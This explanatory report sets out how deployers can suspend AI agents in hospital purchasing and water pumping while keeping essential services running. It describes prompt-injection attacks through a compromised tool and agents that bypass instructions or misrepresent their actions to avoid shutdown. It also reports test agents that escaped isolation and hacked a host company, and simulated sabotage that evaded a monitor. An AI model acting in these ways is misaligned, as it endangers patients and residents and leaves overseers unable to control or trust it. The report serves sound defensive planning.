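# Suspending autonomous AI agents in critical procurement and infrastructure while essential services continue

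## What an agent's authority consists of, and why withdrawing it can do harm

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act through tools, accounts and other systems with little human involvement. Companies, hospitals and utilities have begun to give agents computer work that staff used to do, from checking supplier documents to scheduling repairs. Some of this work supports essential services, those whose interruption endangers life, health, safety or basic economic activity, such as water, power, hospital care and payments. Such an agent may make errors, an attacker may take control of it, or staff may lose track of what it is doing. The deployer (the organisation that uses the agent, as distinct from the provider that supplies the model or agent service) may then have to withdraw the agent's powers within minutes and keep the service going without it.

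### How a model's output becomes an action

The model at the centre of an agent only produces output, mostly text. Suppose a hospital's stock of surgical gloves runs low. The software around the model sends it the agent's instructions, the stock figures and a list of available tools, each with a short description. The model returns a few lines of text requesting that the ordering tool be used to buy forty boxes of item 2207 from a particular supplier. This request has no effect until a separate program reads it, checks it against any rules the hospital has set, logs in to the purchasing system with the agent's account credential (a password or digital key), and places the order. The program then sends the result back to the model as text, and the model produces the next request.

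*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate co-authored with five other agencies, describes an agentic system as a model plus external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It lists the privilege to execute actions among an agent's key attributes. Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on the power to halt AI systems, adds sensors, actuators, cloud infrastructure and the human users. In both descriptions, the power to spend money or move water lies outside the model.

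An agent's authority is everything it is able and permitted to do: its credentials, its permissions, its spending limits and the tasks delegated to it. What an agent is able to do can differ from what it is permitted to do. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its access allows both. To know what it would have to withdraw, a deployer therefore has to list what the agent's accounts can do, which may be much more than the agent's job requires.

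Withdrawing authority blocks an agent at the point where a request becomes an action. Once the bank has cancelled the agent's access, a payment request fails whatever the model outputs. An instruction to stop, however, is just more text for the model to process. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and that some may misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. An attacker who hides instructions in a supplier's email (a technique known as prompt injection) also reaches the model through the text it reads. A model may well comply when told to stop, but suspension is needed mostly when its compliance is in doubt.

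A purchasing agent may hold an account in the purchasing system, a key to the bank's interface, a mailbox and logins to a dozen supplier portals, and it may have started other agents with their own access. Perez observes that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. An agent that can issue itself a new key can also undo the withdrawal of its authority. This is one reason to follow the guidance and bar agents from changing their own privileges.

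### Restriction, suspension and shutdown

A hypothetical hospital has an agent that can place orders of up to €5,000 each with approved suppliers and approve any invoice that matches an order. A clerk notices that the agent has accepted new bank details for a long-standing supplier. The hospital has three options.

Restriction removes part of an agent's authority. The hospital lets the agent keep ordering and preparing payments, but a member of staff releases each payment. In *Agentic AI In The Water Sector*, Dhanasekar and Moskovitz (2026) propose limits of this kind for normal operation. An agent may be allowed to draft emails to vendors but not send them, or to change chemical dosing by up to 10% without asking.

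Suspension temporarily removes all of an agent's authority to act, pending a review of whether to restore it. The hospital disables every account and key and cancels every delegated task. The software may still be running and the model may still emit requests, but none of those requests takes effect.

Shutdown ends the running software. If a technician stops the program at 10:00, the agent's bank key still works for anyone who holds a copy, the payments the agent approved at 9:40 still leave the bank's queue at noon, and suppliers still ship the orders they have received. Shutdown can therefore leave more authority in place than suspension does, although it sounds like the most drastic of the three measures. Neither measure recalls the queued payments. These are unfinished actions (orders, payments or commands already sent or queued, whose outcome is not yet known), and someone has to trace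 each one.

### Two cases: purchasing and pumping

If the hospital's agent keeps running while it is faulty or under an attacker's control, it may pay forged invoices or order four thousand boxes when the hospital needs forty. It may also drop an item from the reorder list, and nobody notices until the shelf is empty two weeks later. Much of the immediate loss is money, and the hospital may recover some of it.

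If the agent stops completely, reordering stops too. How soon this causes harm depends on the item. The hospital may have enough gloves for three weeks but only enough of a particular cardiac catheter for two days. Suppliers whose invoices go unpaid eventually hold back deliveries. Staff who step in by telephone may repeat an order the agent placed an hour earlier. Catheter orders cannot wait a few days, as payments usually can, so the agent's authority to order and its authority to pay need different treatment.

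The hospital needs a safe state, a condition in which people can leave a stopped system without causing new harm. Here that might mean holding prepared payments, letting standing orders for critical items run, and having a buyer place the remaining orders by hand. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". Perez points out that such provisions rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

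The other case, also invented, is a water utility whose agent decides when to pump treated water into a tower, from which it flows down to a town. The task is realistic. *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (Chandrasekeran, 2025), a white paper for the International Water Association, gives as its example of agentic AI a system that adjusts pump schedules in real time, balancing demand forecasts against electricity tariffs.

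Dhanasekar and Moskovitz describe what can happen if such an agent errs and keeps running. It might misread a sensor as showing a fire crew drawing water, and open a valve that drains a tank. An agent optimising pressure and another optimising energy might endlessly override each other's commands and destabilise the system.

Switching off the pumps, though, is unsafe, because the town then has only the water left in its tower. Suppose the tower holds 2,400 cubic metres above the level that keeps up pressure, and the town draws 400 cubic metres an hour in the morning. A full tower lasts six hours. An agent that saves money by waiting for cheap electricity will often have let the level fall, and if only a quarter of that volume remains, it lasts ninety minutes. After that, pressure drops, upper floors lose their supply, and dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes through leaks.

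Freezing the last command is no better as a general rule. If that command was "on" and the tower was nearly full, the tower overflows. A more plausible safe state is to run the pumps on a simple automatic rule that starts them at one water level and stops them at a higher one, with an operator watching. This needs no AI, but it costs more in electricity than the agent's schedule.

The hospital and the waterworks also depend on each other. Corman (2026) told a US House subcommittee in his testimony, *Research-Driven Resilience*, that the water sector has the least tolerance for downtime and that any disruption to water will disrupt healthcare. His project focuses on functions whose loss would contribute to deaths or public panic after 24 to 48 hours. Corman was discussing hostile attacks, but a badly planned suspension that leaves the pumps off would do the hospital the same harm.

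### The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out on 1 May 2026, according to the release notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026). CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It mainly concerns agents built on large language models, and one of its scenarios is close to the hospital case.

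In that scenario, an organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and vendor communications. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it evaluates these permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation had classed as low-risk. The attacker has no access to the payment system, but sends crafted requests through the tool that lead the agent to use its own access to modify contracts and approve payments, without setting off an alert. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a party with low privileges prompts a party with high privileges to misuse them.

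The resulting audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. An audit log typically records which account did what, when, and whether the account had permission. Here the right account acted with real permission, so the entry for a fraudulent approval looks the same as the entry for a proper one and does not show where the request came from.

This scenario is hypothetical, and the guidance gives no figure for how often anything like it happens. The attacker's power over contracts and payments comes entirely from the agent's authority, so suspending the agent removes that power even if nobody has yet found the compromised tool. Suspension does not stop the other agents, which may continue to act on altered contracts. A deployer that waits for its own logs to show a problem may wait a long time.

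That last problem can arise without an attacker. In *AI Guardrails #4*, part of a series for water utilities, Bochman (2026) argues that authorised agents can drift, hallucinate or optimise towards unintended results, and that traditional security monitoring doesn't register any of this as an anomaly.

The six agencies conclude that organisations should use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and should never give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping or simplifying the process may carry less risk. The rest of the document is not entirely consistent with this advice. The agencies begin by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend controls for high-stakes actions,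 such as requiring human approval as well as agreement among several agents. They evidently expect some organisations to go beyond the limits they advise.

### What agents are used for in 2026

Most of the evidence on procurement comes from companies that sell the software, so it deserves less weight. One of the more detailed accounts is SAP's *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller* (2026). Lemvigh‑Müller, a Danish wholesaler, sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers, and around 60% of the confirmations come back as unstructured documents such as PDFs. A chain of agents now reads them, compares price, quantity and delivery date with the original order, and updates the company's data. Procurement officers still handle complex cases and exceptions. The agents change records that other people act on, but the account does not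 mention them making payments.

Other uses are closer to payment. In an SAP article, Amy Hillcox of the Hackett Group, a consultancy, says that agentic procurement is in its early days. She says adoption is highest in payables management, which handles what a company owes its suppliers and is where a forged invoice would arrive.

Zycus' *Procurement AI Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 240 senior procurement leaders for a software vendor, found that 9% of teams have autonomous AI operations. It also found that 82% of leaders want AI to negotiate for them but only 6% use it to do so, and that respondents expect AI's share of procurement work to rise from 11% to 35% within two years. The report calls its headline maturity figure an aspirational upper bound, so even 9% may be an overestimate.

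Hospitals appear more cautious. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*, most uses are administrative. At Intermountain Health, a group of 33 hospitals, an agent triaged over 150,000 IT incidents in five months, and others reschedule appointments and help contest denied insurance claims. In the supply chain, Genesis Automation Healthcare's *Following Its AHRMM26 Debut, Genesis Opens Agentic AI Design Partner Program* (2026) describes an agent that analyses operating-room costs and recommends savings. The company's president says the agent acts only if a healthcare professional chooses to follow its advice, and that hospitals want it that way. An agent that both orders supplies and approves invoices has more authority than any that these hospitals or their suppliers describe.

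According to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, the control systems maker Emerson has announced five agents for power and water plants that monitor equipment and recommend actions, with a launch due in autumn 2026. In Rio de Janeiro, the water company Águas do Rio uses AI to watch 15 groups of pumps for signs of wear. Exame's *Com IA preditiva, Águas do Rio antecipa falhas e acelera consertos* (2026) describes a system that alerts maintenance staff and leaves the repairs to them, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. Bochman thinks that only the best-resourced utilities should consider experimenting with agents in or near operations, and that the other 99% should wait.

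Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, however, writes in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that AI systems already manage energy distribution and industrial process controls. Her article names no utility where this happens, and part of what she describes may be older forms of automation. In the better-documented examples, infrastructure operators mostly stay within the six agencies' advice, while procurement has started to exceed it in payments.

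### Late stops and needless stops

Even the simplest stop can fail in two ways, which Perez illustrates with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The opposite failure is pressing the button for no reason, which can injure riders. The choice is still fairly easy with an escalator, because stopping it deprives people of very little.

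The wider an agent's authority, the more damage it can do in each hour that the deployer hesitates to suspend it. But when an agent does a large share of the work, other people have stopped doing it. At Lemvigh‑Müller, 100,000 confirmations a year come to roughly 400 each working day, and the company expects to free the equivalent of three to four full-time employees for other tasks. A needless one-week suspension would leave some 2,000 documents for employees who by then have other work. A wholesaler could probably manage that backlog, but a hospital with two days' stock of a catheter might run out.

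When a water utility suspends an agent, the staff who could take over its work may already have left. Corman cites a figure of 57% of operators expecting to retire within ten years, and Chandrasekeran lists the ageing workforce among the reasons for utilities to adopt AI. The utilities that most want an agent to run their pumps may have the fewest people who can run them without it. Bochman, in *AI Guardrails #3*, urges utility leaders to take operational dependency on such systems seriously before switching them on.

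The more a service relies on its agent, the more harm a late or needless stop does. Neither stopping at the first doubt nor waiting for proof avoids both risks. The deployer can reduce the harm of a needless stop in advance by keeping people and equipment ready to run the service without the agent.

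## Preparing the service to run without the agent

A deployer that can run a reduced version of its service without the agent can suspend the agent on suspicion alone. The minimum service is the reduced level of an essential service that must continue during a suspension. A task's tolerable outage is the longest the task can go undone before the minimum service fails. The fallback is the staffed and tested way of delivering the minimum service without the agent. Once the deployer has set the minimum service and each task's tolerable outage, it can work out how large a fallback it needs.

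### From a list of tasks to a tolerable outage

The first step is to list what the agent does. The purchasing system's logs and the agent's sent mail are a better guide than its original job description, because staff tend to give a useful agent more work. Even these records may miss some AI. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper about regulated financial firms, Shelby (2026) observes that AI often enters a firm inside a vendor's product, or through a team that adds it to a workflow without recording it.

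The list should also cover whatever depends on the agent, as CISA and eight other agencies recommend in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). (Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.) In the hospital, the program that plans the operating theatres may read delivery dates from the agent's records. If so, the program will keep scheduling operations around those dates after the agent stops, even though nobody is updating them.

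The deployer then notes which essential service each task supports, if any, and sets the minimum level of service and the tolerable outage. For an order, the tolerable outage is how long the stock will last minus the supplier's delivery time. An order for catheters with two days' stock and next-day delivery can wait one day, while an order for gloves with three weeks' stock and two-day delivery can wait nineteen. The purchasing department can't set these figures alone, because a surgeon has to judge whether a different catheter would do.

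| Task | Essential service | Minimum service | Tolerable outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering critical hospital stock | Surgery and emergency care | 120 essential orders a day | One day for the scarcest items |
| Approving invoices | Hospital care, indirectly | Pay suppliers of essential items on time | Days or weeks, depending on due dates |
| Comparing suppliers' prices | None | None | Months |
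| Scheduling the pumps | Drinking water and firefighting | Keep the tower above the level that maintains pressure | Ninety minutes to six hours if the pumps are off |
| Shifting pumping to cheap hours | None | None | Indefinite, at a higher electricity bill |

The water utility's agent does the jobs in the last two rows with the same commands, but they are worth separating. Only the first has to continue during a suspension, and it is much simpler than the second.

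A time limit alone is not enough, because an agent can fail without stopping. Shelby gives the example of a model that scores loan applications for a lender entering a new market. The applicants change, but the model keeps scoring every application on time. Its decisions get steadily worse while every availability measure looks healthy. He therefore proposes that firms also set a limit on errors, beyond which they treat the service as failed. For the hospital, that limit might be two wrong essential orders in a day. Someone has to check a sample of the agent's orders against the shelves to know when the agent has exceeded it.

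### When a fallback is real

Shelby sorts AI dependencies by criticality, which is how badly an important service would suffer if the AI failed, and substitutability, which is how easily the service could continue without it. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and time, "degradable" if the service could fall back on people or fixed rules within its tolerance, and "irreducible" if it has no workable fallback.

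Criticality and replaceability combine into four tiers. Tier 1 holds critical dependencies that have no alternative. The board should know about each of them, and engineers should be working to make them replaceable. Tier 2 holds critical dependencies that do have an alternative, and the firm should rehearse using it. Tier 3 holds tools that have no alternative but matter little. The danger is that staff gradually come to use them for critical work. Tier 4 holds tools that are unimportant and replaceable, and these need only ordinary monitoring.

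A dependency can change tier even if the agent stays the same. One of Shelby's examples is an AI assistant that answers a firm's customers. The assistant belongs in Tier 2 as long as the firm keeps a contact centre that could take over, but every cut to the centre's staff moves the assistant towards Tier 1. The hospital's ordering agent is in Tier 2 when the hospital has six trained buyers. If only two remain, the agent is in Tier 1, even if the hospital's register still lists it in Tier 2, because two buyers can place only 50 of the 120 essential orders a day.

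This reasoning supports his main claim, that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". He sets three conditions for a human fallback: the firm has staffed it, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. A firm that discovers its fallback does not meet these conditions should treat this as one of its most serious findings.

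The paper offers no incident data to support these claims. Its cases are invented, its categories depend on judgement, and Shelby lists finer measurement as future work. The tiers also don't specify how long an outage is tolerable, so a deployer needs to establish that separately. The claim about fallbacks hardly needs data, though, because a plan that requires six buyers fails if the hospital employs two.

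### How people lose the work

Staff who no longer do a task get worse at it, and nobody notices while the agent works. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause operators to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this effect. In it, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers counted how often the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in examinations done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the software came into routine use, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

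The 95% confidence interval for that six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study had no control group, and according to the review, a change in the mix of patients or the season could account for some of the difference. How well the result applies to other work is also uncertain. The Polish doctors still performed every examination themselves, whereas a purchasing agent takes over the whole task, which suggests a larger loss of skill. Placing an order is probably easier to relearn, though, than spotting a small growth on a moving image.

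A buyer who returns to ordering after a year may be out of practice, and she may also find that her login has expired, the catalogue has changed, and the agent has moved half the glove orders to a supplier she has never dealt with. She also needs records she can trust. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records, which the agent can't alter, and test whether the copies can be restored. For the hospital, these would include the supplier list, contract prices and a recent stock count.

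Regular practice deals with most of this, and it need not take much work away from the agent. If the six buyers each place 25 orders by hand one day a month, they handle 150 of the roughly 8,400 orders the hospital places in a month of 21 working days. The agent still places more than 98% of the orders.

Practice days maintain staff skills, but only an exercise shows whether the whole arrangement works. A tabletop discussion won't reveal an expired login, so the hospital should cut the agent off for a day at least once a year, with a manager ready to end the test if an essential order is at risk. It should record the time until the first manual order goes out, the number of orders per buyer and the number of mistakes. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI-controlled machines in critical infrastructure, call for substantial investment in simulation training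 and exercises. They point out that stress and information overload degrade human judgement in a crisis, so results from a calm exercise are likely to overstate how well staff would perform in a real one.

### Five kinds of fallback

The table compares the main options, with rough estimates for the hospital and the waterworks.

| Fallback | Speed | Capacity | Cost | Failure it can share with the agent |
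|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Minutes if on duty, otherwise hours | About 25 orders per buyer per day | Wages and regular practice | False stock records, the same network outage |
| Fixed-rule automation | Seconds to minutes | All routine cases, no unusual ones | Moderate to build, plus upkeep of the rules | A wrong sensor reading or stock figure |
| A second model | Minutes if already connected and tested, otherwise weeks | Close to the agent's | A second contract and separate testing | Hidden instructions in the same emails, the same tools or cloud service |
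| The same agent, only reading and drafting | Minutes | As many drafts as staff can check | Low | Every fault in the agent's judgement |
| Stock or storage | Immediate | A fixed quantity | Capital, space, expired goods | An agent that has already let the buffer run down |

The last column matters most, and how much it matters depends on why the deployer suspended the agent. A second model helps if the first provider withdraws its service. It helps much less if a forged email fooled the first model, because the second will read the same email and may hold the same permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend going back to an earlier version of the agent when its behaviour becomes unpredictable. This undoes a bad update but doesn't fix any flaw that both versions share.

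Buyers can process orders faster if the agent drafts them for approval. If a buyer needs eighteen minutes to place an order but only six to check a draft, six buyers can clear 450 orders in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, more than the hospital's full volume. However, this restricts the agent rather than suspending it, and still relies on the agent's judgement, which is in doubt. A buyer who checks 75 drafts a day will probably spot a wrong quantity but may well miss a changed bank account. Buyers also cannot tell from the drafts that the agent has dropped an item from the reorder list. This arrangement suits a hospital that trusts the agent's work but fears that someone has stolen the agent's payment key.

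Fixed rules are underrated. A reorder rule such as "when fewer than 60 boxes remain, order 40" needs no AI and isn't affected by forged emails. But it depends on a correct stock count, and it fails when the supplier discontinues the item.

In some infrastructure, people are too slow to serve as the fallback, so it has to be automatic. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing load on an electricity grid within milliseconds. They cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that discusses putting non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls.

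Stock and storage give another fallback more time to take over, but they don't do the agent's work. Most deployers will therefore want such a buffer and at least one other fallback from the table.

### The hospital's buyers

The hospital's agent places 400 orders a day, of which 120 are essential. The hospital has six buyers who could take over, and each can place 25 orders a day by hand.

Six buyers can place 150 orders a day, enough for the 120 essential ones and 30 others. The other 250 each day go into a backlog, which reaches 1,250 after five working days. The backlog is harmless at first, but an order for gloves that could wait nineteen days becomes essential on the twentieth. The number of essential orders therefore rises above 120 a day as the suspension continues, and eventually exceeds what six buyers can place. The hospital can run like this for a couple of weeks, perhaps longer,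 but not indefinitely.

Four buyers can process 100 orders a day, 20 fewer than the number of essential orders coming in. How long the hospital can manage with this shortfall depends on its stock. If the buyers process essential orders as they arrive, 100 are waiting after five working days, so each new order waits a day. After fifteen working days, each new order waits three days. An item that can tolerate only one day's delay is therefore at risk from the end of the first week, and one that can tolerate three days' delay is at risk from the end of the third. The buyers can reduce the risk by first ordering the items with the least stock. This protects the catheters, but the shortfall continues and the delays shift to items with more stock.

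At 25 orders per buyer per day, the hospital needs at least five buyers to meet the minimum service of 120 orders, and a sixth allows for one being ill. That rate gives each buyer eighteen minutes per order. During a suspension, buyers must also check that the agent has not already placed the order. If the check takes six minutes, each buyer manages fewer than 19 orders a day and all six manage about 112, eight short of the minimum. An exercise would reveal this extra time, which a desk estimate would probably leave out.

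Besides adding staff, the service could use simple reorder rules. If these handled 40 of the 120 essential orders, four buyers could place the other 80 with some capacity to spare. A larger stock of the ten or twenty scarcest items would also help, and might cost less than another salary.

### The water tower and the local controllers

At the waterworks, the first fallback is the local controller that most pumping stations already have, a small industrial computer that switches the pumps by simple rules. The utility can store the last operator-approved pumping schedule in the controller and set it to follow that schedule whenever the agent's commands stop. This works only if the agent has no permission to change the stored copy. Otherwise the controller may run a schedule that the faulty agent wrote.

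The water stored in the tower determines how long an operator has to take over. Suppose the utility suspends the agent when the tower is half full, with 1,200 cubic metres usable. If the pumps are off and the town draws its usual 400 cubic metres an hour, the water lasts three hours. If the pumps follow the stored schedule and deliver 300 cubic metres an hour, the tower loses only 100 an hour and the water lasts twelve hours. On a hot day, when the town draws 500 an hour, the water lasts six hours with the same schedule.

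A schedule can also be badly wrong for the day. If the approved schedule keeps the pumps off from 7:00 to 10:00 to avoid expensive electricity, the water in this example's tower falls to its limit by 9:45. So the controller also needs a rule that starts the pumps whenever the water falls to a set level, even if the schedule has them off.

The utility can calculate how much water to hold in reserve. If an operator needs two hours to reach the station and take control, and the town may draw 400 cubic metres an hour in that time, the reserve is 800 cubic metres, a third of the tower's capacity. The utility should bar the agent from letting the tower fall below that level. Holding the reserve raises electricity costs, because the agent has less stored water to use while it waits for cheaper power.

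The controller and the agent may read the same level sensor. If that sensor reads full when the tower is half empty, both will leave the pumps off. A pressure gauge at the foot of the tower gives an independent reading. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other instruments or with their own senses.

Their guidance supports this arrangement in general terms. It recommends that operators ensure any process involving AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and that they set performance and safety thresholds below which it does so. It also recommends adding the AI's possible failures, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to existing safety and incident procedures. When buying equipment with built-in AI, operators should specify when the AI features can be turned off, keep that control themselves, and ask whether the equipment works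 without a constant connection to the vendor.

The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A utility that follows this advice would let its agent propose schedules and leave the low-level rule to the controller. The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for how long a fallback must hold or how often staff should practise, so a utility has to work these out from its own storage and travel times, as above.

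### Urgent purchases by public buyers

EU law normally requires a competitive procedure for contracts above certain values, so a public hospital or municipal waterworks cannot simply buy from whoever delivers fastest. Suspending an agent often doesn't trigger this requirement, because buyers who place orders by hand under existing contracts are not awarding a new one. The requirement becomes a problem when the fallback needs something that no contract covers, such as temporary purchasing staff, or catheters from a new supplier because the agent let the old contract lapse.

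Article 32 of the EU's procurement directive (2014/24/EU) allows a public buyer to negotiate directly with a supplier, without publishing a notice, in cases of extreme urgency. The urgency must result from events that the buyer could not foresee, must not be attributable to the buyer, and must leave too little time for a competitive procedure. The buyer may purchase only what is strictly necessary, which usually means enough to last until it can hold a competition. The EU's utilities directive (2014/25/EU) contains a parallel exception.

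The condition about attribution exists to stop a buyer from avoiding competition by waiting until it is too late to hold one. A deployer without a fallback may have trouble meeting it. Suppose a hospital hands its ordering to an agent, moves its buyers to other work, and then has to suspend the agent. The hospital could have foreseen this, since government agencies had been advising deployers to plan for it, and it created the shortage of buyers itself. An entirely new kind of attack might count as unforeseeable, but the hospital would still have to explain why it could not order catheters without the agent. The directive does not mention AI, and it is uncertain how a court would weigh these facts.

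A hospital in this position might buy the catheters anyway to protect its patients. A competing supplier could then ask a court to declare the contract ineffective. The directive provides an accelerated open procedure, with at least 15 days for tenders instead of the usual 35, but even that is far too slow for an item with two days' stock.

Holding the competition early is safer. Under a framework agreement, a public buyer selects suppliers and fixes terms in advance, then orders as needed. The hospital could set up one agreement for temporary purchasing staff and another for a second source of its scarcest items. It could then use both on the first day of a suspension without having to prove urgency.

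### Does the law require a fallback?

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a legal duty to keep essential services running when AI is interrupted. Each sector's rules would set the minimum level of service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. He argues that neither existing continuity law nor the new AI laws impose such a duty.

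He cites three sets of US rules as continuity law: the HIPAA Security Rule on health data, two electricity grid reliability standards from the regulator NERC, and the handbook that bank examiners use for business continuity. All of them deal with emergencies or recovery, and he says none requires the capacity to deliver the service without AI. The HIPAA provision supports his claim. It covers processes that protect the security of patient data during an emergency, so a hospital could comply and still run out of catheters. His choice of grid standards is less convincing because it omits another NERC standard, EOP-008, which requires grid operators to maintain a backup for their main control centre and test it every year. EOP-008 does not mention AI, but it does impose a duty to keep an essential service going.

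AI legislation adds little. The EU's AI Act says only that developers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup plans. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring certain measures, including moving an operation to a backup system.

Perez does not test his claim against the EU's three main laws on continuity, and it holds up differently against each.

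NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers most larger hospitals and water suppliers. It requires business continuity measures, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. But the directive is about the security of network and information systems, so a hospital might comply with a plan to restore the same agent from a backup. It is also doubtful whether an organisation's own decision to suspend an agent counts as an "incident" under the directive. Perez's claim therefore largely holds for NIS2.

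The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) comes closer to what he wants. Sharma and Pursiainen list the eleven sectors it covers, which include health and drinking water. The directive focuses on the essential service itself and defines an incident as any event that could significantly disrupt that service. Critical entities must be able to resist such events and recover from them, with business continuity measures and alternative supply chains. But these duties apply only to organisations that a national government has designated as critical, and they begin ten months after the government notifies the organisation. Governments had until July 2026 to designate them, so for many entities the duties will start in 2027. The CER also excludes matters covered by NIS2, and a suspended agent could fall under either directive.

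In finance, Perez's claim is too broad. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in the financial sector, requires banks to keep critical functions going when technology fails, test their continuity plans at least once a year, and prepare a way out of contracts with important technology suppliers. Shelby reads it as covering any AI system that supports a financial service. He also describes a UK regime that goes further and comes very close to the duty Perez proposes. British firms must set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and stay within it under severe but plausible scenarios, and the regulator has said this applies to AI as to any other technology. A British bank whose payments stop for longer than its limit after it suspends an agent has broken the rules.

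None of these laws specifically requires a service to be able to run without AI. A bank could meet its obligations by switching from one model to another, but that would not help if the same forged emails misled both.

The case for a new duty is therefore strongest for hospitals and waterworks, where a manager who cuts idle buyers or operators saves money immediately while patients and residents bear most of the risk. The obvious objection is cost, and where operators are scarce, requiring a small utility to employ them does not increase the supply. A lower minimum for small utilities or a shared regional pool of operators might address this.

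The duty could also discourage timely suspensions. If a hospital breaks the law whenever its service falls below the minimum, suspending an agent it has doubts about carries a legal risk that leaving the agent running does not, at least until something goes wrong. The legislator could avoid this by making it an offence to have no fallback, rather than to fall below the minimum. An inspector would then ask for the staff rota and the results of the last exercise, and a hospital with both in order would have no legal reason to delay suspending the agent.

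## Deciding when to suspend, and who may decide

A trigger is an observation that justifies restricting or suspending an agent. Organisations need to agree on triggers in advance because people who can stop something often don't. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, such as those that are too fast or too high, even though the rules require them to go around. Pilots at least have a clear rule and years of training, which a hospital manager who hears about an odd invoice on a Friday evening will lack unless the hospital has provided them.

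### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Hospital purchasing agent | Water-pumping agent |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden act | Tries to add a company to the list of approved suppliers | Tries to overwrite the schedule stored in the pump controller |
| A pattern across many acts | Places nine orders of €4,900 with one supplier in a day | Lets the tower sink a little lower each night for three weeks |
| Loss of oversight | Orders keep reaching suppliers, but the log shows no new entries | The level sensor or the command log goes silent |
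| A credible outside warning | A supplier says it never changed its bank details | The agent's provider reports stolen access keys |

A forbidden act is one that no legitimate task requires. An attempt should count even if the purchasing system blocks it, because whatever caused the attempt is still there and may next cause an act the system doesn't block. The list of forbidden acts should be short, because staff will learn to ignore it if it includes ordinary mistakes, such as an agent opening a record it has no permission to read.

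A case from July 2026 shows how early such a trigger can come. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate and set up a message board, and 700 of them then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single message between two supposedly isolated agents would have justified a stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, about monitoring it overhauled after the incident.

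An agent may drift past its limits through a series of steps that each look sensible, so there is often no single forbidden act to catch. Perez considers this a more common failure than open resistance. He cites a benchmark of realistic tasks in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. He also cites a test by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Neither result comes from a working purchasing department, but they suggest that drift produces detectable signs.

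To find those traces, the hospital has to look beyond individual orders. Its agent may place orders of up to €5,000, so nine orders of €4,900 each pass the check, although they total €44,100. A daily total per supplier would reveal them. If the agent has dropped an item from the reorder list, no check on individual orders can reveal it, but a weekly list of items with falling stock and no existing order would.

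Loss of oversight is a trigger even if nothing else seems wrong. Perez found this principle in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. Railway staff then warned drivers by clipping small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. The hospital can apply the same rule to its logs by having a program that the agent cannot access record a "still running" message every minute, and restricting the agent when ten minutes pass without one. Most of these gaps will come from a full disk or a broken connection, so restricting the agent and setting a deadline for restoring the log is a more sensible first step than suspension.

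It is unsafe to assume that all is well because the monitor reports nothing. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, against the automated monitoring it uses to detect sabotage by its own models. Axios reports that half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and that the monitoring caught only eight every time. The attacks were specially designed, so the result is weak evidence about everyday errors.

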